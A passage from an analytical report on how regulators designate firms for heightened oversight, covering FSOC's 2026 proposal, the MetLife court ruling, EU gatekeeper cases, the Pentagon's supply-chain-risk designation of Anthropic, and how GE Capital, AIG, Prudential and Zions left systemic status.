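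The proposal also distinguishes a "risk" from a "threat." A risk could do "significant" damage to the economy and would justify asking regulators to act. A threat, which section 113 requires, would have to be able to do "severe" damage. FSOC offers no number to mark the difference and asks the public to suggest how to measure it.

Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) point out that the emphasis on economic growth is new. FSOC would treat obstacles to growth and economic security, which could include financial regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. It would consider growth again when weighing the costs and benefits of a designation. A weak economy can damage the financial system, but a lending boom also looks like growth while it lasts, so officials could use this criterion to avoid designating a dangerous company while its risks were building.

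FSOC voted unanimously to publish the proposal and took comments until May 14. It reviewed them at its July meeting and was still working toward a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not list the guidance on the agenda for the September 29 meeting. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force.

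The FSOC Improvement Act would put part of the new approach into law. Before proposing a designation, FSOC would have to consider whether other measures, such as action by an existing regulator or by the company itself, could deal with the threat. The bill still needed to pass the Senate in late March 2026, according to ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the fund industry's trade association. If it does not become law before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

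### The dispute over the 2026 proposal

Bessent argued that the four early designations showed the shortcomings of singling out firms, and that existing regulators usually had the expertise to deal with a risk. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said it was extremely difficult to predict how distress at such varied companies would affect the system. He also thought designation inevitably picked winners and losers, and doubted that rules designed for large banks would suit other businesses. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, agreed that the bar for designation should be very high. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called the designation power itself ill-advised.

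Jonathan Gould, the comptroller of the currency, described the MetLife designation as one of the worst abuses of government power he had seen in his career. He had been on the team that helped MetLife during that process, so he knew the case well but was not a neutral judge of it.

Three advocacy groups made the opposing case in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026). They pointed out that FSOC has no power to regulate activities itself, so an activities-first approach depends on agencies that can ignore its advice. They accepted that FSOC should give such advice, but not as a substitute for designation when the danger comes from one firm. They also argued that a cost-benefit test is contrary to the law and that it favors inaction, because a company's compliance costs are much easier to calculate than the value of preventing a crisis.

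The cost-benefit test worries critics because its result can depend on small differences in the chance of a company's collapse, which nobody can estimate that precisely. As a made-up example, suppose a collapse would cost the economy $500 billion and designation would cost $300 million a year. If designation cut the yearly chance of collapse from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit would be $500 million a year, and the company would qualify. If it cut the chance from 0.05 percent to 0.025 percent, the benefit would be only $125 million a year, too little to justify designation.

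The proposal deals with some of this. FSOC would consider benefits it could not quantify, and would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would also assess the company assuming a weak economy and stress across the industry. Even so, a company could use any uncertain estimate to contest its designation. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by leaving the likelihood of failure out of its score.

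The advocacy groups cite Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank as firms that looked healthy shortly before they failed. Silicon Valley Bank is a poor example because its supervisors already knew about many of its problems. The groups' argument that designation is a precaution is stronger. Stricter capital rules help most while a company is still healthy enough to raise money, which is also when it looks least likely to fail.

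The main drawback of the new process, which FSOC acknowledges in its economic analysis in the Federal Register, is that trying other approaches first and weighing costs may delay action against a threat that designation would handle better. FSOC judges the delay worthwhile because the process would avoid unnecessary designations and treat competing firms more equally.

The two sides disagree sharply about mortgage lending. The advocacy groups say that nonbank lenders now make two-thirds of all mortgages, and they want FSOC to consider designating some of them. William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also considers these lenders essential, but he told FSOC that this was a reason to avoid disrupting them. Section 113 requires FSOC to consider a company's importance as a source of credit but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

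### A power that officials have stopped using

The charter of the FSOC committee that considers nonbank designations requires it to meet every quarter. The committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a report by the inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the inspectors general found no failure to carry out the law. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under detailed review.

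In *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, a commentary on the 2026 proposal, the lawyer Lofchie calls FSOC "inherently a political creature" that follows the president's party. The changes in the guidance support this view, but the record of designations supports it less clearly, because the Biden administration made none either.

Timing may be part of the reason. In 2019, FSOC committed to seeking public comment before changing its guidance, and the Biden administration's version took effect only in that administration's last year. MetLife's designation had taken about 17 months from the start of the third stage, so a similar case begun under the new guidance would not have finished before the next administration took office. Officials could have started earlier under the 2019 guidance, but they considered its process unworkable.

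The advocacy groups think an unused power might still make companies more careful, and warn that weakening it will encourage companies to take more risk. But that effect depends on companies believing that FSOC might act, and they have little reason to when a committee does not meet for more than four years.

The law also makes inaction easier to defend than action. Dodd-Frank lists supervision of risky nonbanks among FSOC's duties, but section 113 says only that FSOC "may" designate a company and sets no deadline for considering one. FSOC must explain each designation in writing, and the company can challenge it in court. If FSOC does not designate a company, section 113 does not require it to explain why or give anyone a right to challenge the decision.

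## What courts have required of a designation

Of the four companies that FSOC designated, only MetLife challenged its designation in court (Paul, Weiss, 2016), and a federal judge overturned it. In Europe, technology companies have challenged designations based on numerical thresholds and lost. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic challenged a Pentagon designation in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. How much officials had to prove in these cases depended largely on how legislators had written the conditions for designation.

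### What FSOC had to show about MetLife

Judge Collyer's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) describes a long process. FSOC told the insurer in July 2013 that it had reached the final stage of review. Over about a year, MetLife's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC proposed the designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and approved it by 9 votes to 1 in December. Its written explanation was about 300 pages long.

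Section 113 limits the court to deciding whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious," a test that American courts apply to most agency decisions. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgement. Judges may not overturn a decision merely because they think it unwise. The agency must also follow its own published policies or explain why it is changing them.

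MetLife first argued that FSOC had no power to designate it. More than 30 percent of its assets and 25 percent of its revenue came from abroad. The banking law that defines financial activities refers to insurance "in any State," so MetLife said its foreign business did not count and it fell short of the 85 percent test. FSOC pointed out that in 2000 MetLife had told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial work, and had gained a useful legal status by saying so. Collyer sided with FSOC because the law counts any assets "related to" financial activities, which clearly included foreign insurance companies.

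FSOC lost on everything else she decided.

### The promise to assess vulnerability

FSOC's 2012 guidance reserved three of its six categories (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) for judging how vulnerable a company was to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six to assess how much damage the company's distress could do. It did not assess how likely distress was, and told MetLife that neither the law nor the guidance required it to.

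FSOC's lawyers argued that the same features matter for both purposes. For example, an insurer that relies on short-term funding is more likely to get into trouble and, when it does, more likely to sell assets in a hurry. At the hearing they added that a vulnerability test would set a standard that was too high and falsely precise. These points are reasonable, but the lawyers also insisted that FSOC's position had been "consistent all the way along," even though it had published the opposite policy.

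Collyer found the guidance and the designation plainly inconsistent. FSOC was free to change its policy without proving that the new one was better, but it had to admit the change and give good reasons for it. Instead, it denied that anything had changed. FSOC could have avoided this defeat by writing different guidance in 2012, or by openly amending that guidance before designating any company.

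### Exposures without losses

FSOC had also committed itself to defining a threat as harm to the financial system severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. To show this for MetLife, FSOC mostly added up how much money other firms had at stake. Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements (contracts through which an insurer borrows from institutions), and FSOC wrote that they "could sustain losses." It did not estimate how much they would lose or which of them would get into difficulty.

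FSOC also would not subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay. It reasoned that creditors might sell the collateral quickly, which would push down prices and hurt other investors. Collyer replied that this was a reason to count the danger as a forced sale of assets instead of a direct loss. FSOC had counted it as both without estimating the size of either, and she wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

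Losses can be much smaller than exposure. Suppose the holders of the $30.6 billion in securities recovered 90 percent of it, and no institution held more than 2 percent of the total. Together they would lose about $3.1 billion, and no institution would lose more than about $61 million. FSOC might still have found a danger, perhaps because the news would start a panic, but it would have had to explain how losses of that size could damage the American economy.

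Collyer added that FSOC's approach would have suited the other standard in section 113, which concerns a company's activities. FSOC had relied only on the distress standard, which requires a causal link between the company's distress and the damage. The same evidence might therefore have made a stronger case under the activities standard, but it might still not have been enough, because FSOC's definition of a threat applied to both.

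### The refusal to weigh costs

FSOC openly declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife. It argued that Congress had deliberately left a cost-benefit comparison out of section 113, since other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require one. It also said the costs would come from the Federal Reserve's later rules, not from the designation. It asked the court to defer to its reading if the law was unclear.

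Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs of about $9.6 billion a year. The statute in that case let the agency regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary," and the Court held that the agency could not make that finding without considering cost. Section 113 requires FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. Collyer decided that cost was one of them, since billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more likely to fall into financial distress.

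This is the weakest part of the opinion. The pollution law required regulators to decide whether regulation itself was appropriate, while section 113 uses "appropriate" only for extra risk factors that FSOC may choose to consider. Capital rules also exist to make a company safer, so the claim that they would weaken MetLife needed evidence. Her practical objection is more convincing, because FSOC counted the benefits of rules that nobody had written yet but said it was too early to count their costs.

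*MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* (Lambert, 2016) reported that the Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, strongly disagreed with the ruling. The government announced an appeal on April 7, 2016, the day the court unsealed the opinion. *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, by the law firm Dechert, predicted that the appeal would outlast the administration that brought it. Dechert also thought that if FSOC lost again, it would need rigorous empirical analysis of how a company's distress would cause the harm. That August, MetLife (2016) filed its brief defending the ruling. FSOC settled the case in January 2018, under President Trump, according to the encyclopedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. No appeals court decided whether Collyer was right, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling.

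### How European thresholds shift the burden of proof

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for large "gatekeeper" platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds that include a market value of at least €75 billion and a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can rebut the presumption only with well-supported arguments that clearly call it into question.

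The European Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its European revenue was modest. It also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Google, whose services most TikTok users also used. The General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the EU's Court of Justice, rejected these arguments in *ByteDance v. Commission* on July 17, 2024. It accepted that the company's worldwide value reflected its financial strength and its potential to make money from European users. It also noted that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

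The Commission had a much easier task than FSOC because, once it had established the numbers, it did not have to forecast any harm. ByteDance had to show that the numbers were misleading. If Congress had turned FSOC's numerical screen into a similar presumption, FSOC could have stopped after checking MetLife's accounts, and MetLife would have had to produce the missing estimate of losses and prove that it was small.

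Companies can rebut the presumption. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify, although they met the user thresholds. But these companies persuaded the Commission itself, and when ByteDance went to court, the court was unwilling to reopen the question.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. A platform with an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, becomes "very large" and takes on extra duties, such as yearly assessments of the risks it creates. A company can dispute the user count but cannot avoid the designation by showing that its platform is harmless.

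Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed the count. Its website had about 83 million monthly users, but it sold both its own stock and goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part made it a platform under the law. Zalando estimated from its sales figures that about 30 million users should count. In *Zalando v. Commission*, decided on September 3, 2025, the General Court agreed that the retailer's own sales were not a platform service. It still ruled against Zalando, because the company couldn't identify from its records which visitors had seen the outside sellers' offers, and the Commission could therefore count all 83 million. A law on AI could apply the same rule to a developer that had not kept proper records of its training compute.

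Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the risks to society that social networks do and that the extra duties violated its rights, including its freedom to do business. In *Amazon v. Commission*, decided on November 19, 2025, the General Court held that legislators had wide discretion and had not clearly erred in thinking that a huge marketplace could spread illegal goods and content. American courts would probably be similarly lenient toward a threshold that Congress wrote into law. An agency's threshold would have to survive the arbitrary-and-capricious test, but the agency would have to defend it only once, not for each company.

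### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic excluded the company as a supplier, whereas a systemic designation puts a company under closer supervision because others depend on it. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which barred its AI model, Claude, from sensitive military systems. The label involved no finding about how many people relied on Claude and no duty to make the model safer. The case still matters for AI oversight because it shows how judges treat an official's decision to single out a frontier developer.

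The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it as a risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

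Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and companies must challenge designations under each in a different court. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described the 2018 law, one of the two, as rarely used and contrasted it with the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

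| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect on September 25 | Request for a rehearing undecided in November |

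### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin began with the wording of the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, secretly add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it. She read this as a power to act against covert attacks. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on certain contract terms, even if officials find that supplier difficult to trust.

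The evidence for the designation was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. His chief concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted uncontested evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the military deploys it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that this danger exists with any company's AI model, but said Anthropic was different because it had lost the government's trust.

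The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated the conclusion without discussing any alternatives. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

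The timing also weakened the government's case. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin concluded that the real purpose was to punish the company for publicly criticizing the government, and that this violated the First Amendment. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

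Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. The constitutional right to a fair process protects a company when an official label damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Hesai's label as a "Chinese military company" had made it ineligible for some contracts. The D.C. Circuit held that, unless there is a specific need for urgency, officials must notify such a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. In Anthropic's case, a reply could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the Pentagon acted on it.

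### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit gave national security more weight from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach."

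In September, Katsas and Rao held for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports their reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. They also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair process. Henderson dissented, reading the law to mean that a contractor that openly sets limits on its product and honestly enforces them does not create this kind of risk.

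Differences between the two laws explain part of the conflict. The 2018 law covers risks from "any person," so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also judged the same events differently. Lin treated the government's words and haste as proof of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a security reason for the decision.

The Pentagon has a real interest, since an army cannot plan around a tool that may refuse a lawful task. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review. But in AFPI's response to her ruling, he argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason to stop buying from the company, but a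 weaker one for applying a label written for saboteurs or for issuing the order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the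 full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the full court does, the dispute shows how an official can use a case-by-case power as a bargaining tool. Hegseth threatened the designation to win a contract term, and the official who assessed the risk was also the negotiator. A law on frontier AI could assign those jobs to different officials. A numerical threshold gives better protection against retaliation, because an official cannot move a company across it for criticizing the government.

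### What an AI designation would need to survive in court

A body that designated AI developers one by one would need to state its standard in advance and then follow it. A standard such as "models that may pose serious risks" gives a developer no way to plan and a judge little reason to believe that the body treats similar companies alike. After MetLife, the body's lawyers might still prefer a vague standard because it commits the body to little. It is safer to define the harm and the kinds of evidence that count, and to amend the definition openly when the technology changes.

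The body would also need to forecast harm. Suppose it finds that a new model can break into software used by 3,000 hospitals. Suppose also that 2,400 of them install security updates within a week, and that the developer's safeguards block most attempts at misuse. If the body wrote only that attackers "could" shut down 3,000 hospitals, it would repeat FSOC's mistake. It should estimate how many of the other 600 hospitals attackers could realistically disrupt, and for how long. The safeguards are comparable to the collateral in MetLife's case. The body can conclude that they will fail, but it should cite tests that support this.

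AI has a much shorter history of disasters than finance, so such estimates will be rough. But Collyer asked for reasoned predictions, and a range based on stated assumptions would probably meet that test. Legislators could spare the body most of this work by creating a presumption, as the EU did for gatekeepers. The developer usually knows the most about its own model, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence.

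Costs are easier to handle in advance, because Congress could say in the statute whether the body must weigh them and so avoid the argument over what "appropriate" means. If it must, the body needs to know what duties will follow from designation. The cost of a yearly report is easy to estimate, but the cost of delaying a release by six months depends on the product and its competitors.

Notice and a hearing need not take as long as they did for MetLife. Under *Hesai*, the designating body must provide only a warning, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing, which could take only a few weeks. If a developer planned to release a dangerous model within days, the body could argue urgency, but it would need facts about that model. Lin rejected a general appeal to national security as grounds for skipping notice, and the government had already published its whole record on the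 court's docket.

The remedy depends on the kind of error. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected them. Lin set Anthropic's designation aside because she found that it also violated the substance of the law. If an AI body chose the right company but gave it too little notice, a court might therefore leave the designation in place while the body corrected the mistake.

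### Secret criteria

Classified criteria make several of these requirements harder to meet. Under the June 2026 executive order, officials use a secret benchmark to decide which AI models are covered. MetLife won by comparing FSOC's decision with its published guidance, and a developer cannot make that comparison without seeing the standard. Judges can examine secret material in private, but the developer's engineers would not be there to point out errors like the one about remote access to Claude.

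The courts have not banned secret evidence. The rule in *Hesai* covers only unclassified material, and the D.C. Circuit had applied the same rule to foreign groups that the government listed as terrorist organizations. A workable compromise would be to publish the test's subjects and passing mark but keep the questions secret. The developer could receive its own results and an unclassified summary of the reasons for the designation.

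A developer might also have no right to a hearing if the label brings only voluntary testing. Under the rule Lin applied, damage to a company's reputation entitles it to a hearing only if the label also takes away a legal right. An agency could start with a voluntary scheme and a secret test and face little legal risk. If Congress later attached a release ban to the same test, it would need to add the missing procedures.

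### Who decides what the statute means

When FSOC asked Collyer to defer to its reading of Dodd-Frank, it relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still give weight to an agency's expertise.

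FSOC would find it harder today to defend its interpretation of a "threat" to financial stability. In 2012 it required "significant" damage to the economy, and in 2026 it proposed requiring "severe" damage. A judge could now decide that the law supports only one of these readings, or neither. Judges' own readings can also favor the government. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on a dictionary to interpret the 2018 law in the Pentagon's favor.

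Under *Loper Bright*, agencies have more room on facts and predictions, which judges still review under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion. If a statute covered "dangerous AI models" without saying more, judges would decide what "dangerous" meant. If it told the Commerce secretary to set a threshold by regulation after considering certain capabilities, judges would mainly ask whether the secretary had stayed within that instruction and explained the choice. An agency that tried to cover frontier developers under an older law, written for banks or military suppliers, would have the least protection in court.

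## How firms leave a designation or stay below the line

A company can escape heightened oversight by becoming less dangerous, by changing its legal form, or by lowering the figure officials use on the day they measure it. These methods can look the same on paper, and a company may combine them. AI developers have their own ways of doing this, such as dividing a business among affiliates, but banks and insurers have done it for longer and their methods are better documented.

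### GE Capital's way out

FSOC rescinded GE Capital's designation on June 28, 2016, less than three years after making it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) explained what the company had changed and why that was enough.

In 2013 FSOC worried most about how GE Capital borrowed. The company was the largest US issuer of commercial paper (short-term IOUs sold to investors), with $43 billion outstanding, and money market funds held a significant amount of it. If GE Capital had run into trouble, several of those funds might have been unable to repay investors in full, and frightened investors could have pulled their money out of the whole market. GE Capital also held loans much like those of the largest banks, so a hurried sale would have pushed down the value of the banks' assets. Its customers included 57 million American consumers and 201,000 small businesses, some of whom would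 have had to find another lender.

General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion in assets, including sales that began in 2013. The largest piece was Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets, which became a separate public company. GE Capital also sold $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing and $50 billion of commercial real estate, and Goldman Sachs took over its last US deposits.

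| GE Capital, $ billions | End of 2012 | Early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 549 | 265 | −52% |
| Loans and leases | 277 | 72 | −74% |
| Short-term funding | 98 | 14 | −86% |
| Commercial paper (part of short-term funding) | 43 | 5 | −88% |
| Highly liquid assets | 57 | 77 | +35% |

General Electric also reorganized GE Capital, absorbing the old lending company and moving its businesses into a new one, with separate subsidiaries for American and foreign assets. The remaining businesses mainly financed aircraft, energy projects and General Electric's industrial customers. The parent took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt. It also replaced GE Capital's credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line of its own.

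To decide whether GE Capital still met the legal standard for designation, FSOC looked at what had changed since 2013 and reassessed the three routes by which the company's distress could spread. By the end of 2015 no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper, so its default could no longer start a run on those funds. The company had enough liquid assets to cover all its short-term funding, which made a forced sale of its assets less likely. It had also stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. FSOC accepted that the company was still complex and would be hard to close down, but thought its failure would now do much less damage. FSOC voted unanimously to rescind the designation, with one member recused, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

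FSOC released GE Capital while it still had $265 billion in assets and more than $100 billion in long-term debt, far above the levels in FSOC's 2012 screen. Because the decision did not rest on a numerical threshold, a company leaving this way cannot know in advance how much it must sell. American Action Forum's *The Unravelling of FSOC* complained that neither the law nor FSOC had properly explained how to leave. GE Capital dealt with the uncertainty by meeting officials periodically for about a year before it applied. FSOC then took less than three months to decide.

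The parent's guarantee is the least convincing part of the case for releasing GE Capital. It protected GE Capital's creditors only as long as General Electric, which FSOC could not designate, was sound. FSOC recognized that the guarantee would fail if both companies were in distress at once. But GE Capital had become much smaller and no longer relied on nervous short-term lenders, so its release would probably have been justified without the guarantee.

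It is harder to say how much of this the designation caused. Kress, a legal scholar, writes in *The Last SIFI* that the designated companies sold businesses to try to escape the label. FSOC's document lists four reasons GE Capital gave for the sales, including good prices and a changed market for lenders funded the way it was. The label is not explicitly among them. The Federal Reserve did not issue its final rules for GE Capital until July 2015, three months after General Electric announced its plan. If the designation influenced the decision, it did so mostly through the prospect of those rules.

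### AIG and Prudential changed less

FSOC released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. Neither had changed nearly as much as GE Capital.

| | Assets at end of 2012 | Assets before release | Change | Vote to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% | Unanimous, one recusal |
| AIG | $549 billion | $498 billion | −9% | 6–3, one recusal |
| Prudential | $709 billion | $832 billion | +17% | Unanimous |

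About nine-tenths of the fall in AIG's assets, from more than $1 trillion in 2007, came before its 2013 designation. After the designation, AIG sold an aircraft leasing company and a mortgage insurer, and its debt fell by 58 percent. But the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)'s *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for ending the designation also relied on a new analysis of existing facts. AIG still had the life insurance and annuities that FSOC had feared customers would cash in at the same time. FSOC now gave more weight to the penalties for cashing them in and to how customers had behaved when other insurers got into trouble.

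The members explained their votes in *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members*. Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, dissented because AIG's annuity business had grown and the policies were as easy to cash in as before. He also thought the new analysis relied on failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions. Richard Cordray of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that AIG had become smaller "simply because its business model blew up," whereas GE Capital had reduced its risks deliberately.

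On the other side, Mark McWatters, who chaired the credit union regulator, was confident that FSOC members would not designate an unknown "Company X" with AIG's current accounts. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also voted for release. She thought AIG had become less of a threat and that the chance of release gave designated firms a reason to reduce their risks (Hamilton, 2017, *Fed's Yellen Said Vote to Free AIG Was Based on Firm's Changes*).

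The members even disagreed about whether the vote had succeeded. The law requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving," and six votes are two-thirds of nine but not of ten. The Treasury secretary ruled that the recused member did not count as serving on that matter, and a majority upheld the ruling. Melvin Watt, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, objected that the law required seven votes. A statute can prevent such a dispute by stating how recusals count.

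Prudential's release is harder to defend because the firm had grown. Kress calculates from Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) data that its securities lending rose by 13 percent, its derivatives by 37 percent and its repurchase agreements by 45 percent. (In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm borrows cash by selling a security and promising to buy it back.) FSOC acknowledges in its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) that some of Prudential's business had not changed materially. It also lists some improvements. Prudential had cut its long-term debt by 31 percent and held more equity for its size, large banks had less exposure to it, and New Jersey's insurance regulator had gained new powers over the whole group. But much of FSOC's reasoning again depended on a lower estimate of how many customers would cash in their policies.

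Kress argues that FSOC's release of Prudential was unlawful. FSOC wrote in 2012 that its yearly reviews would focus on material changes at the company or in its markets, but he says it instead overruled its own earlier judgement. He also criticises the evidence FSOC used to estimate withdrawals. One estimate relied on AIG's experience in 2008, when an $85 billion government loan reassured its customers. Another relied on insurers that failed in the early 1990s, which were small and collapsed while markets were calm. FSOC had cited AIG's low score on a common measure of systemic risk as a reason to release AIG, but it dismissed the same measure a year later, when Prudential ranked third among American financial companies.

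The criticism of the evidence is strong, but the procedural argument is weaker, because a promise to "focus" on changes does not clearly rule out correcting a mistake. Roy Woodall, FSOC's insurance expert, had already suggested in 2017 that the focus on changes might conflict with the law, under which the test is whether the company meets the standard now. FSOC also had good reason to re-examine its fears about policyholders after Judge Collyer faulted it for not estimating losses in MetLife's case. FSOC would have been more candid if it had said that the 2013 designation was a mistake.

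Companies can draw mixed lessons from the releases. GE Capital sold half its assets, while Prudential waited, paying extra compliance costs that it estimated at $135 million a year. In November 2016 Prudential asked FSOC to delay its review until an appeals court had ruled on MetLife, and a year later it asked FSOC to resume. Kress thinks Prudential was waiting for friendlier officials, though it could have been waiting for the court, as it said. Either way, companies that expect a new administration to release them have less reason to reduce their risks.

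Watt voted to release Prudential, but in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2018) he pointed out that FSOC had never separately assessed whether the company's activities could threaten financial stability even if it was healthy. He thought Prudential would pass, but wanted FSOC to check both standards before designating or releasing any company.

### Zions merges away its holding company

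Many American banks belong to a holding company, a parent company supervised by the Federal Reserve. In 2018 Zions Bancorporation, a regional lender based in Utah with $66 billion in assets, merged its holding company into its bank, which already held 99.7 percent of the group's assets. Zions mainly wanted to lose its systemic status, according to American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label*.

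During the 2008 crisis, large investment banks became bank holding companies to get government support. Congress did not want them to drop that status once the danger had passed, so it included Section 117, which lawyers call the "Hotel California" provision, in the Dodd-Frank Act. The section covers any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and received capital from the government's bailout programme. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve still supervises it as if FSOC had designated it.

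Zions only just fell under the provision, with about $51 billion in assets on the test date and $1.4 billion received from the Treasury, which it repaid in 2012. It was hardly the kind of investment bank Congress had in mind. It was the first case under the provision, according to National Law Review's *FSOC to Consider First Case Under Dodd-Frank's Hotel California Provision* (2018).

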